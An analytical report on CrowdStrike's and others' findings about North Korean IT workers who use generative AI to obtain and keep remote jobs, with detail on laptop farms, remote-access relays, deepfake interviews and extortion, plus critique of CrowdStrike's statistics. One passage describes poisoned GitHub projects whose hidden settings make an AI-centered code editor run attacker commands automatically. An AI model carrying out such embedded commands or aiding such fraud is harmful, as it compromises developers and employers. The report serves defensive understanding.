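# CrowdStrike's findings on generative AI in North Korea's IT-worker fraud

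## How the fraud works and what CrowdStrike reported

The security company CrowdStrike uses the name Famous Chollima for a North Korean group whose members take remote technical jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Their wages go to the North Korean state. CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report*, released on August 4, 2025, covers July 1, 2024 to June 30, 2025. CrowdStrike reported that the group had infiltrated more than 320 companies in that period, 220% more than in the year before, and had used generative AI (models that produce text, code, images, audio or video on request) at every stage of getting and keeping the jobs. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2025) made the stronger claim that the group had used AI to "automate every phase" of the program.

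The counts come from OverWatch, CrowdStrike's threat-hunting team, which looks for intruders in the data that CrowdStrike's software collects from customers' computers, user accounts and cloud services. The team therefore usually sees the fraud only after a customer has hired someone. For the earlier steps, CrowdStrike relies more on incident investigations and what other companies have published.

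The fraud is older than the AI tools. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, the U.S. State Department, Treasury and FBI published *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers*, which describes most of the method.

### One hire, step by step

A worker first needs an identity. According to Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, a June 2025 account of the scheme, workers steal identities, rent them from willing owners or get them from services that fabricate them. They match the identity to the job's location, so a US employer sees a US applicant with a plausible name, date of birth and identification number. Some then use Photoshop, or pay a forger, to put the worker's photograph beside a real person's details on documents. The US State Department, Treasury and FBI listed passports, driver's licenses, diplomas and utility statements among the forgeries.

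To give the identity a history, workers also set up email and LinkedIn accounts and post code samples on GitHub, where developers share their projects. Prosecutors in St. Louis said one group also built websites for invented companies that could pass as former employers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* (December 2024). Some of these sites listed home addresses as offices. The text included a translation of the Latin filler that designers leave in unfinished pages, with a line about nobody who "loves pain because it is pain".

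The worker then applies, often through a staffing or contracting firm, which Microsoft considers the easiest way in. In the cases behind CrowdStrike's *2024 Threat Hunting Report* (2024), the résumé typically showed one prominent former employer, some lesser-known ones and no employment gaps. Workers who already have a freelance position sometimes recommend colleagues to the same company.

The workers rehearse for interviews from scripts, which include a reason they must work remotely. If a worker cannot appear in person or on camera, someone else may take their place. The St. Louis defendants allegedly paid Americans to attend interviews, and later work meetings, under the false names. An accomplice also helps the identity pass online background checks.

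Investigators call such accomplices facilitators. They open accounts on job sites, buy phone numbers and lend their bank accounts. Microsoft found advertisements that presented the role as a partnership with a remote candidate in a competitive market, so some people who answer may know that the arrangement is dishonest but not that North Korea is behind it.

The worker needs the facilitator once the employer ships a laptop. The worker gives the employer the facilitator's address, and the facilitator signs in to the laptop and leaves it running on a local internet connection. A home or office that hosts such machines is called a laptop farm. The new hire appears to the employer's systems to be working from an ordinary American address. Some facilitators forward the laptop abroad instead.

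The worker controls the laptop from another country in one of two ways. The facilitator can install remote-access software such as AnyDesk, TeamViewer or RustDesk, which many companies use for technical support. Or the facilitator can attach a small device, such as a PiKVM or TinyPilot, that relays the screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet and needs no software on the laptop. Workers usually add a virtual private network, which hides where they are connecting from.

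The remote-access software these workers use can also help expose them. In April 2024, CrowdStrike responded to the first of several such incidents, and its OverWatch team then searched other customers' systems for remote-access software combined with suspicious network connections. CrowdStrike reported that the team found more than 30 other affected customers within two days. Its analysts also compared each account's activity with what someone in that role would normally do.

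Most of the workers are in China. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by eleven governments that track breaches of UN sanctions, puts the number there at 1,000 to 1,500. North Korea also sent teams to at least seven other countries, including Russia and Laos, and some people work from North Korea itself. Some victims told Microsoft that the workers were among their most talented employees, but the insiders CrowdStrike investigated in 2024 did very little of the work they had been hired for.

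In the last step, the employer pays the salary into a bank or payment-platform account under the borrowed name or the facilitator's own. The money may then pass through several companies or cryptocurrency, and much of it ends up in China. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder the proceeds of IT work and cryptocurrency theft. In one case that the law firm Willkie (2025) summarized, US prosecutors alleged that the defendants had deceived at least 64 companies, and they traced $866,255 from ten of them to a Chinese bank account.

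### Why the wages are worth the trouble

UN sanctions have closed most lawful ways for North Koreans to earn money abroad. Security Council Resolution 2375 forbids member states to give North Koreans work permits, and Resolution 2397 required them to send home, by December 2019, every North Korean earning income in their territory. A North Korean developer working remotely under an American identity gets around these rules in the employer's country, because on paper the company has not hired a North Korean. The salary arrives in foreign currency, which the state needs for purchases that sanctions are meant to prevent.

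It is also a large salary by North Korean standards. In 2022 the U.S. State Department, Treasury and FBI estimated that a North Korean IT worker abroad earned at least ten times as much as a North Korean factory or construction worker abroad, and in some cases more than $300,000 a year. The government withholds up to 90% of overseas workers' wages. Most IT workers answer to bodies that develop weapons, chiefly the Munitions Industry Department, which oversees the missile program. The agencies also cited credible reports that IT workers faced excessive hours, constant surveillance and, in some instances, forced labor.

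Each worker brings in more money by holding several jobs at once, and CrowdStrike estimates that workers likely hold three or four at a time. In the St. Louis case, superiors allegedly ordered some workers to bring in at least $10,000 a month and held "socialism competitions" with bonuses for the top earners. One salary of $100,000 a year comes to about $8,300 a month, which falls short of that target, but two such salaries exceed it. Employers pay a full-time salary however many hours the worker puts in, and a worker who loses one of four jobs still has income from the other three. Workers also often have several false identities each and share them within a team, so using a false identity doesn't limit them to one employer.

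### Stolen data and extortion

A hired worker has a legitimate login that gives access to source code and internal documents. Most workers seem to want only the salary, but CrowdStrike found that workers had taken sensitive information in a limited number of incidents, and that some had tried to copy data out through Git (a system for storing and sharing code), SharePoint and OneDrive. The FBI's public notice *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (January 2025) warned that workers were copying whole code repositories to personal accounts. Ordinary developers do this too, as the FBI acknowledged, which makes the theft hard to recognize. The notice also warned that workers could collect passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, and use them to work from a device the company does not control.

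The security company Secureworks documented one case in detail. A contractor who started in mid-2024 copied proprietary data almost immediately, according to The Record's *The latest in North Korea's fake IT worker scheme*, and the company soon dismissed the contractor for poor performance. Emails then arrived with samples of the stolen data attached. Another email demanded a six-figure sum in cryptocurrency in exchange for not publishing or selling the data, Business Insider reported. Secureworks would not say whether the company had paid, but noted that sanctions would prohibit many companies from paying.

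Secureworks said it had not seen such ransom demands in earlier schemes, but they may not have been new. The St. Louis indictment covers a conspiracy of about six years, and prosecutors allege that its members threatened employers with leaks multiple times. One employer refused to pay, and the worker published its proprietary information, which cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Extortion has remained secondary to collecting salaries. Sophos' *NICKEL TAPESTRY expands fraudulent worker operations* describes salary as the main source of income and extortion as an additional one, with the risk of extortion highest after a worker is dismissed. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) still described the scheme similarly, with data theft and extortion "in some cases".

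### What the name covers

CrowdStrike names hacking groups after animals that represent their countries. North Korea's is the "Chollima", a winged horse of Korean legend. According to CrowdStrike's profile page, *Famous Chollima*, the group has been active since at least 2018 and probably works under the Munitions Industry Department. CrowdStrike previously tracked it as "BadClone".

CrowdStrike uses the name for fake employees and also for campaigns that infect software developers with malware, including the programs BeaverTail and InvisibleFerret. In these campaigns, the North Korean operator often poses as a recruiter and targets people looking for a job. A typical lure is a coding test that infects the applicant's computer when the applicant runs it.

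A campaign in January and February 2026 required even less from the victim and did not depend on anyone being hired. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the group targeted cryptocurrency and blockchain companies with software projects that looked genuine. It hosted most of them on GitHub and sent at least one directly over the messaging service Telegram. The projects contained hidden commands, some of them in the settings that tell a code editor what to do with a project. When a developer opened the project in a particular AI-centered editor, the editor ran the commands automatically, giving the attackers access.

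Other companies divide the same activity differently. The table gives the main equivalents.

| Company | Name for the fake workers | Separate names for related activity |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Famous Chollima | None; the same name covers the malware campaigns |
| Microsoft | Jasper Sleet (formerly Storm-0287) | Coral Sleet (formerly Storm-1877), Moonstone Sleet |
| Google (Mandiant) | UNC5267 | UNC5342 |
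| Palo Alto Networks | Wagemole | Contagious Interview |

Other companies' labels correspond only approximately to CrowdStrike's Famous Chollima. CrowdStrike's profile lists Jasper Sleet and Storm-1877 as other names for the group, but Microsoft tracks them as two clusters that use similar techniques. Microsoft has since renamed Storm-1877 Coral Sleet, as ITPro's *Is your new hire an AI clone* notes. Sophos' *NICKEL TAPESTRY* lists Famous Chollima as equivalent to its own label, but Sophos uses its label only for the worker schemes, which it regards as several clusters of activity, not one organization.

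Governments and researchers who start from the North Korean state classify these operations differently again. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found IT workers under the defense and atomic energy ministries, the security services, the ruling party's Office 39 and the Munitions Industry Department, which has the most worker companies. It lists the Contagious Interview malware campaign as having an "unconfirmed affiliation". Sekoia and Kudelski Security's *Beyond Lazarus*, from September 2026, treats the workers as a force of thousands that complements the state's hacking groups. If the two firms are right, "Famous Chollima" is better understood as a label for a way of working than as the name of a single unit.

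CrowdStrike attributed 44% of all intrusions against technology companies between July 2025 and June 2026 to Famous Chollima. It linked that share to fake workers, but the name also covers the poisoned projects, and CrowdStrike had just widened its statistics to include automated attacks. The published percentage therefore does not show how many of the intrusions began with a job offer. A company that tracks the malware under a separate name would report a smaller share from the same evidence. The 2025 report's figure of 320 is narrower because CrowdStrike counted only cases in which an operative had obtained a job.

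## How the workers use AI to get hired and keep their jobs

CrowdStrike described how the workers use generative AI in applications, in interviews and on the job. It usually sees the fraud only after a worker is hired, so its own evidence is strongest for the last of these. It acknowledged that some technical details "remain speculative" but considered the overall picture clear.

### Applications

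According to CrowdStrike, the workers use AI to write résumés and cover letters, alter photographs for false identities, and build tools that find job openings and track applications. The evidence about photographs comes from a leaked user database of cutout.pro, an AI photo editor, where CrowdStrike found email addresses it had linked to the group's aliases. The addresses show that someone opened accounts with them, but not which pictures they edited. CrowdStrike called it plausible that the workers had altered images for social media profiles or identity documents, but introduced this evidence by stating without qualification that the group uses generative AI to create synthetic identities.

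Okta, which manages employees' logins for other companies, has used similar evidence. Its *The North Korean on your payroll* describes a case in which researchers looked up which online services a suspected worker's email address was registered with. They found job boards, scheduling tools popular with recruiters, coding platforms and document workspaces with AI assistance, all used only for job applications and related tasks. Many honest applicants have accounts like these, but an email address used for nothing else is suspicious.

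AI developers have better evidence about résumés and cover letters because they can examine what users ask their models to write. CrowdStrike cites two developers, Google and OpenAI, for its claims about written applications and tracking tools. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) has a chapter on North Korean government-backed users of Gemini, Google's chatbot. OpenAI was less certain about who its users were. Its *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), a case study from June, reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts that had produced material for apparently fraudulent applications for remote jobs, but that it "cannot determine the locations or nationalities" of the people involved. OpenAI had given the same warning in February 2025, when it banned accounts whose behavior matched a scheme that Microsoft and Google had described as potentially connected to North Korea.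 CrowdStrike nevertheless cited the June findings as evidence about Famous Chollima, without explaining how it had resolved OpenAI's uncertainty about who the users were.

CrowdStrike also drew on Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025). Okta studied the online services used by people whom US authorities or trusted third parties had identified as North Korean agents, especially the facilitators who support the workers. Many employers screen applications with software before anyone reads them, and some of the services help applicants get past it. An AI agent tests an uploaded résumé against screening software and revises it until it does better. Other services fill in application forms and track each candidate's progress.

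Okta was more surprised to find facilitators on recruiting platforms meant for employers. It suggested that they could post close copies of real job ads for front companies and collect résumés from genuine developers. They could also see which applications the screening software rated highly and write their own to match.

Okta could see which services the facilitators had signed in to, but not what they did there, so it inferred the uses from what those services offer. Its account of the fake advertisements is therefore a hypothesis, though a reasonable one, since a facilitator has few other reasons to log in to a recruiter's platform. Okta also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells identity verification and credited this research with improvements to that product.

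### Interviews

CrowdStrike's wording varies most on real-time deepfakes, which replace a person's face or voice during a live video call. In its 2025 report, CrowdStrike wrote in the introduction that the workers "reportedly" use them in interviews, and in the chapter on AI that they "very likely" do. CrowdStrike (2025) also used "reportedly" in a blog post about the findings. In the press release, CrowdStrike listed "conducting deepfake interviews" without qualification among the things the group had done.

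The direct evidence comes from incidents that CrowdStrike's consultants investigated for clients, in which workers searched for terms related to real-time face swapping and to problems with AI webcams. Workers also downloaded a face-swapping app from GitHub and paid for its premium version through PayPal, so they probably intended to use it. CrowdStrike did not report catching anyone using it in an interview, and would rarely be able to, because interviews normally take place before the employer ships a laptop, on a computer that the employer's security software does not cover. A worker who looks for face-swapping software after starting a job may be preparing for the next interview, or for video meetings in the current job. This evidence justifies "very likely", but not the stronger claim in the press release.

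Okta comes closer to direct evidence. It wrote in April 2025 that people strongly suspected of being North Korean personas had used real-time deepfakes in recorded interviews in recent months. It did not say how many recordings there were, who made them or what tied the candidates to North Korea. Deepfake interviews probably do happen, but neither company gives a basis for estimating how often.

A live face swap would let the worker resemble the photograph on a borrowed or forged document. CrowdStrike also considers it plausible that one person could interview several times for the same position with different faces, which would improve the odds of an offer. Before face swaps were an option, workers could pay someone else to attend the interview, as prosecutors say the St. Louis defendants did. That method still works and does not depend on software working throughout a live call.

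There is stronger evidence that the workers use AI to prepare answers. Citing OpenAI's June 2025 findings, CrowdStrike wrote that the workers had used ChatGPT for employment-related questions, coding assignments and preparing for questions they would have to answer live. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found similar use on its own service. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), interview preparation made up 10% of the activity in the accounts it linked to the scheme. Users practiced with mock interviews, asked for sample answers and got help during coding tests.

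Okta also saw logins to services in which an AI agent conducts a practice interview by webcam, then comments on the candidate's lighting, video filters and way of speaking. Okta thinks workers could use these sessions to check whether a deepfake looks convincing, but again it saw only the logins. Honest applicants rehearse with the same services, and interviewers can't easily tell a rehearsed answer from a candidate's own.

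### On the job

CrowdStrike investigated incidents in which the workers, once hired, used generative AI to draft and translate work emails, and chatbots to reply to emails and instant messages. It also reported that they use code assistants, and gave Microsoft Copilot and VSCodium as examples. VSCodium is a general code editor that works without AI, so finding it on a laptop is weak evidence that a worker used AI.

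According to CrowdStrike, the workers need these tools because they are not fluent in English and likely hold three or four jobs at once. CrowdStrike wrote that "industry sources" had seen workers manage several jobs through chat applications that combine many accounts and add AI features. Its source is Okta's research, which supports a narrower claim. Okta saw facilitators sign in to such services and thought they used them mainly to schedule interviews for many false personas. The services can also transcribe, summarize and translate conversations, so they would be just as useful to someone with four jobs.

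An employer can't identify a fake worker from AI use alone because, as CrowdStrike acknowledged, ordinary employees use these tools in a similar way. Many companies pay for code assistants and encourage staff to use them, and a developer whose first language isn't English may translate messages all day. Security software records the same program making the same connections in either case. The useful signs are contradictions, such as a supposed native speaker who translates every message, or a single laptop with accounts for several employers.

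Anthropic could see the requests themselves, and it found that about 80% of the workers' use of Claude was consistent with already having a job. By subject, 61% of the use concerned frontend development (the part of a website or app that users see), 26% general programming and scripts, 10% interview preparation, and 3% server-side development. Anthropic gave no separate share for emails and chat messages, although it described help with both.

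Anthropic concluded that the workers depended completely on Claude. It wrote that they did not appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without it, yet they passed technical interviews and satisfied their employers. As illustration, it published simulated requests modeled on the real ones. In separate requests, users ask how to check whether a programming language is installed, how to use Outlook, and what a smiley made of punctuation marks means. Another user asks for a summary of a work history in simple English that avoids typical AI vocabulary, which suggests that the workers know recruiters look for such vocabulary.

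The requests show gaps in skill and cultural knowledge, but they don't establish "complete dependency." Anthropic could see what workers asked Claude but not what they could do without it. Competent programmers also ask basic questions about unfamiliar tools, and someone with several jobs has good reason to hand over easy tasks. Workers who need little help would also appear less often in this data. Microsoft reported that some victims praised these workers, which is hard to reconcile with a workforce that cannot program at all. More likely, skill varies widely and AI helps the weaker workers most.

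Anthropic also made a firmer claim about where the workers were employed in its website summary than in its full report. The full report attributed the jobs at Fortune 500 companies to public reporting, but the summary presented them as part of what Anthropic had discovered (Anthropic, 2025).

### Account bans and AI-made companies

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the job fraud through public reporting and information that other organizations shared privately. It then improved its tools for matching such leads against activity on its service. In October 2024, its automated checks had also stopped an attempt connected to Contagious Interview, the malware campaign that CrowdStrike includes under Famous Chollima. The operators created four accounts. The system banned two immediately, and the operators abandoned the other two without sending any requests.

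A ban does little to stop a worker who can use another company's model instead. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), which covers 2025, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and GitHub Copilot among the tools the group had built into its fraud, and again includes VSCodium. As in the year before, the group used image services for fake personas, messaging services to manage several accounts, and coding assistants for the work itself. CrowdStrike now also described the coding assistants as a way to evade detection; a manager has less reason to look closely at an employee who delivers acceptable code.

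CrowdStrike's main new finding of 2026, published in its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, was that Famous Chollima had created "entire fake companies" with AI-generated websites, GitHub accounts and email systems to support the job fraud. CrowdStrike considered this the most advanced use of AI among the groups it had observed. CrowdStrike (2026) had already announced in June that the group was using US front companies and AI-enhanced personas to get remote jobs at technology firms.

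A fake company can serve as a former employer on a résumé, answer a recruiter's request for a reference, or pose as a contracting firm and offer several workers at once. A language model can fill the company's website with plausible text in minutes, without leftovers like the translated filler on the St. Louis group's sites. In its brief account of the finding, CrowdStrike does not say how many companies were involved or how its analysts recognized the websites as AI-made, so the account shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

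### What AI changes and what still takes people

The clearest change is that AI can hide a writer's weak English in résumés, emails and chat messages. CrowdStrike, Okta and Anthropic all describe workers or facilitators using it this way. Weak spoken English is harder to hide, though rehearsed answers help.

AI's effect on the workers' skill is less certain. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at institutions such as Kim Chaek University of Technology. Anthropic argues that this limited how many it could send out, and that AI has removed the limit. Okta reached a similar view from different evidence, including logins to free sites that teach programming languages. It thinks the workers learn just enough to get through an interview and keep the job for a while. Even a few weeks or months of salary can be worthwhile if enough workers do this.

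In 2025 CrowdStrike was more cautious about AI in cyber operations generally, writing that AI-generated code "still requires significant human expertise to be effective" and that attackers were using AI to enhance their methods rather than replace them. The judgment about expertise soon became outdated. In most of the hacking operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the work directly. In one Russian espionage campaign, AI agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it. Routine web development is easier than that, so a worker in late 2026 probably needs less skill than one did in 2025.

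AI should also let each worker hold more jobs, because it shortens the programming and correspondence in each job. Anthropic considers it likely that workers can now combine positions in a way that was impossible before, but nobody has measured the difference. CrowdStrike's estimate of three or four jobs per worker comes without an earlier figure for comparison, and workers already held several jobs before they had AI.

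The fraud still depends on people, although CrowdStrike said in a press release that AI automates "every phase" of it. AI can write a career history, but the name attached to it has to pass a background check. Fortune reported that the workers therefore build their AI-made personas on real, verified identities. People have to supply those identities, an address for the laptop and a bank account for the salary. Okta notes that facilitators sometimes complete login checks for the worker or operate the computer themselves.

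AI may still let the scheme run with fewer accomplices. Okta describes a small group of facilitators handling messages and interview appointments for dozens of candidates, each with several personas. One facilitator can probably support more workers than before by using software to translate, summarize and schedule, at least until the company laptops arrive.

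## What the count of 320 companies measures

In the introduction to its 2025 report, CrowdStrike wrote that Famous Chollima insiders had "infiltrated over 320 companies". In the chapter on AI, it wrote that OverWatch had investigated "over 320 incidents" in which operatives obtained fraudulent jobs as remote software developers. CrowdStrike did not explain how the number of companies relates to the number of incidents.

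There can be more incidents than companies, for example when a worker recommends a colleague to the same employer or when the employer fires one false persona and then hires another. There can also be fewer, because one incident can involve several companies. CrowdStrike's 2024 report described "several incidents" in which insiders had targeted more than 30 companies. By 2025, CrowdStrike may have been opening one case per affected customer, which would make the two statements equivalent. That is the simplest reading, but CrowdStrike has not confirmed it.

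If each worker held three or four jobs, as CrowdStrike estimates, as few as 80 to 107 workers could have filled 320 positions. The real number is probably higher, because this range assumes that all of their employers were CrowdStrike customers.

The count also goes by the date of the investigation, which can be long after the date of hire. The insiders CrowdStrike found in April 2024 had started their jobs in early 2023. Some of the 320 companies may likewise have hired the North Korean workers before the reporting year began in July 2024.

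### The 220% increase

A 220% increase multiplies a figure by 3.2, so 320 companies imply about 100 the year before. This matches the 2024 report, in which CrowdStrike identified insiders "applying to or actively working at" more than 100 companies. That count includes companies that had only received an application. If CrowdStrike used it as the baseline, the number of companies that actually hired a worker grew by more than 220%. For example, if 60 of the 100 had hired someone, the increase would be 433%.

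OverWatch also hunted for only about three months of the first reporting year, starting in April 2024, but for all twelve months of the second, so the first year's total is a poor baseline for the second's. If it found nearly all of the 100 companies in those three months, it was finding about 33 a month, compared with 27 a month the following year. This does not necessarily mean the fraud slowed down, because the first searches turned up workers who had been in place for a year or more, leaving less of a backlog for later searches to find.

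A third CrowdStrike figure overlaps with both years. CrowdStrike (2025) attributed 304 incidents uncovered in calendar 2024 to Famous Chollima and classed 40% of them, or about 122, as insider operations. The second half of 2024 falls in both that calendar year and the reporting year with 320 cases, so subtracting its cases from 320 gives the number for the first half of 2025. CrowdStrike did not publish the half-year figure, so the table shows three assumptions about it. All three require that CrowdStrike counted insider cases the same way both times.

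| Assumed insider cases, July to December 2024 | Implied cases, January to June 2025 | Implied monthly average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 53 |
| 61 (half of the year's total) | 259 | 43 |
| 122 (all of the year's total) | 198 | 33 |

Even by the lowest estimate, there were more cases in the first half of 2025 than in all of 2024. The one monthly figure available to check this comes from Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's counter adversary operations. He told Fortune that the company had identified 33 insider operations in March 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*). This fits the bottom row, but that row implies no insider cases in the first half of 2024, when OverWatch's first searches found dozens.

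March 2025 may have been a quiet month. Or CrowdStrike may have grouped several companies into one incident in its 2024 total and counted them separately later, in which case the change in counting method explains part of the apparent jump in early 2025.

### Whether AI caused the growth

In its blog post, CrowdStrike wrote that the group had infiltrated the 320 companies "by using generative AI" at every stage, and gave the 220% increase in the same sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that AI had tripled the number of victims. In the report's chapter on AI, CrowdStrike claimed only that AI tools had allowed the group to "sustain this pace". For attackers in general, it wrote only that AI had "likely contributed" to their speed and scale.

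There is good evidence that the workers use AI, but it does not show how many of these jobs they got only because of it. At least four other things could have raised the count.

Better detection is the most serious alternative explanation. After the first cases, CrowdStrike developed more than 20 hunting leads, which combine data from computers and user accounts, and added new detections to its software, so its analysts knew what to look for by the start of the next reporting year. Employers had also heard more about the scheme from indictments and FBI warnings, and were probably more likely to ask for an investigation.

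Growth in CrowdStrike's customer base can account for only a small part of the 220% increase, unless other attacks fell sharply. New customers would bring more intrusions of every kind, but the total number of intrusions with a human operator at the keyboard rose by only 27% in the same year.

The growth would look smaller than it was if CrowdStrike had stopped counting companies that had only received applications, and larger if it had switched from counting grouped incidents to counting individual companies.

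North Korea may also have assigned more people to the work. CrowdStrike did not estimate how many workers accounted for either year's total. AI could have contributed to such an increase, because North Korea could send out more workers if AI shortened the time needed to train each one.

CrowdStrike could test several of these explanations with data it probably has. If better detection drove the increase, many of the workers found after July 2024 would have been hired before then, and running the newer searches on older data would reveal cases that OverWatch had missed. Counting only companies that were customers in both years would remove the effect of new customers. Counting the distinct workers and the jobs each one held would show how much of the increase came from more workers and how much from more jobs per worker.

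AI's contribution is harder to isolate. The most useful evidence would be a team's job offers per hundred applications before and after it adopted AI, or a comparison of teams that used AI heavily with teams that did not. Job platforms and AI developers each hold part of that information.

The same ambiguity appears in CrowdStrike's announcements of its May 2026 report on financial services. *Now Live* (2026), a CrowdStrike blog post, reports that Famous Chollima doubled its operations and that AI tools "could make" the tactics of North Korean groups more efficient. The press release, which Asia Pacific Defence Reporter reprinted, states that the group doubled its operations "using AI-generated identities", which presents AI as part of how the group grew rather than as a possible advantage.

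### CrowdStrike's counts since mid-2025

CrowdStrike's next annual figure covered calendar 2025. Its 2026 Global Threat Report states that Famous Chollima's activity doubled compared with 2024. In the press release, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that this activity had "more than doubled" and that incidents linked to North Korea as a whole had risen by more than 130%.

Gerut applied the doubling to the IT-worker scheme alone, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier numbers. Doubling the 122 insider cases gives 244. If at least 198 of those fell in the first half of 2025, at most 46 remain for the second half, or fewer than eight a month. CrowdStrike found 33 in March 2025 and 45 in March 2026, so a drop that steep in between is unlikely. The doubling more plausibly covers everything CrowdStrike files under the name Famous Chollima, including the malware campaigns, which would mean that 304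 incidents became roughly 600.

The two March figures are the closest to a like-for-like comparison of insider cases, and they show a 36% increase. A single month can be unusual, so this is weak evidence about the trend, but it suggests much slower growth than 220%. Meyers also told Fortune that he had investigated about one North Korea-related attack a day in 2025 and closer to two a day in 2026, though these were not limited to fake workers.

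The opening statistics in CrowdStrike's 2026 Threat Hunting Report include percentages but no updated total for the 320 companies. CrowdStrike attributed 55% of all nation-state intrusions and 44% of all intrusions against technology companies in the year to June 2026 to Famous Chollima. Neither percentage can replace a count, because a group's share can rise when it does more or when other attackers do less.

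The 44% is also far higher than the share implied by CrowdStrike's June 2026 report on the technology sector, published two months earlier. That report, which covers April 2025 to March 2026, attributed 47% of state-sponsored interactive intrusions to Famous Chollima. Criminals accounted for 65% of all interactive intrusions in the sector, which leaves at most 35% for states. Famous Chollima's share of all interactive intrusions was therefore at most about 16% (47% of 35%).

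The likely cause of the rise in the group's share from 16% to 44% is the wider scope of the Threat Hunting Report, which counts automated attacks, possibly including the poisoned software projects. The June figures cover only intrusions in which a person operates the victim's systems directly. Real growth can't explain the whole rise, because the two reporting years share nine months. If each quarter had about the same number of intrusions, the group's share in April to June 2026 would have to be about 110 percentage points higher than in the same months of 2025, which is impossible. CrowdStrike did not publish the 2026 figures on the old basis, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference comes from the wider scope.

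The June percentage has also caused confusion in the press. *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (Collins, 2026) reported a share of state-sponsored intrusions as a share of all attacks, which makes the group's share about three times too large. CrowdStrike's announcement added to the confusion. It also attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions to groups linked to China, and 58% and 47% add up to more than 100%. TechInformed explained that CrowdStrike had left Famous Chollima out of the breakdown by country because the group's volume would skew the data.

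### The scale beyond CrowdStrike's customers

CrowdStrike does not detect workers at companies that use another security supplier, or contractors who work on their own computers. It can also miss a worker who controls a company laptop through a hardware device and otherwise behaves like a normal employee. If its identifications are correct, at least 320 companies were affected worldwide.

Some identifications may be wrong, because an employee who secretly works from abroad or pays someone else to do the job can leave similar traces. In 2024 CrowdStrike checked its findings with the affected companies, which should have removed many such errors. Missed cases probably outnumber false alarms, so the total is most likely too low.

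The growth rate is more likely to be too high than too low, because CrowdStrike keeps expanding its monitoring, and a wider search finds more workers even if their number stays the same. During 2025, for example, CrowdStrike opened its managed threat-hunting service to data from other suppliers' products.

Okta measured an earlier stage of the fraud, the job interview. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* links more than 130 identities used by workers and facilitators to over 6,500 initial interviews at more than 5,000 companies. The interviews took place over four years ending in mid-2025, and Okta regards them as a small sample of the scheme, according to CyberScoop. The Record reported that only about half of the companies were in technology and about 27% were outside the United States.

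Okta's figures come to about 50 interviews per identity, which fits a strategy of applying almost everywhere. But not every interview leads to a hire, and dividing CrowdStrike's 320 by Okta's 5,000 would not give a success rate, because the two companies studied different employers over different periods. Okta withheld part of its method to keep the workers from learning how it had found them, so outsiders can't check how it linked identities to North Korea or interviews to identities.

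Gerut cites a UN estimate that the whole scheme earns $250 million to $600 million a year, and reports that international sanctions monitors said in January 2026 that it had reached 40 countries. At an assumed salary of $100,000, that revenue would require 2,500 to 6,000 jobs held for a full year. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that there are 1,000 to 1,500 workers in China. If each held three or four jobs, they would hold a similar number, 3,000 to 6,000. CrowdStrike's 320 would then be between 5% and 13% of the total.

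This agreement depends heavily on the assumed salary and on workers keeping their jobs for a year, which many do not. Gerut reports that employers in the US case with 64 victim companies paid about $943,000 in total, an average of less than $15,000 each. At that average, even the lower revenue estimate would require about 17,000 employers a year, and CrowdStrike's 320 would be about 2% of them.

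## How employers and US authorities have responded

CrowdStrike followed its 2025 account of Famous Chollima's use of AI with six one-sentence recommendations for employers: stricter identity checks, deepfake tests in interviews, tighter control of remote access, checks on connected devices, monitoring of workplace messages, and training for hiring managers and IT staff. It gave no figures on how often any of these measures catches a fraudulent worker. Cases from 2024 to 2026 give a better idea of what works.

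### Checks before the hire

CrowdStrike recommends that employers rigorously investigate applicants' backgrounds and confirm that their online profiles are genuine. These checks work best against invented identities. A worker who uses the identity of a real American with a clean record can pass the background check, because it returns the real person's record.

In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains other companies' staff to recognize cyberattacks, unknowingly hired a North Korean IT worker as a software engineer after four video interviews and a clear background check. The application photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. Once the company laptop arrived, someone began loading malware onto it, and KnowBe4's security team cut it off the same evening. *North Korean IT Worker Infiltration Threats Expose Risks for Organizational Cyber Resilience*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, cites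 the case as a clear example of the damage such insiders can do, but KnowBe4 said it had lost no data.

In a July notice, the FBI (2025) advised employers to call schools and former employers directly and to compare an applicant's photo and contact details with social media profiles. But a fake company with its own website and email can answer such a call. According to the FBI's October 13 notice, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), workers also pay to apply through other people's networking accounts, which often have years of genuine activity.

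Forged documents can be easier to recognize when compared with each other. Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* (2026) describes five likely North Korean workers the security company helped investigate that year. An Australian organization suspected three employees in healthcare of posing as Chinese nationals. Two of them had passports issued in the same city one day apart, identity cards with identical validity dates, and addresses on the same street. Someone had photographed both passports with the same model of iPhone, eight minutes apart. The documents looked genuine at first glance, but both supposedly Chinese electricity bills contained links to an Arizona utility's website.

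In another case, the identification numbers were valid and only the photograph was false. The name, date of birth and driver's license location matched those of a person whose mugshot police had posted online, but the faces differed. An automated check of the numbers would have found nothing wrong.

CrowdStrike recommends a "real-time deepfake challenge" in interviews, which means asking the candidate to do something that face-swapping software handles badly. The FBI suggested in 2025 that candidates wave a hand in front of their face, which "may prompt a malfunction in AI generated video". It also suggested having them point the camera out of a window and answer questions about where they claim to be. A hand wave is easy to try, but better software may cope with it, and it can't expose a real person who attends the interview for someone else. The October 2026 notice lists appearing on camera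 among the services workers pay Americans for.

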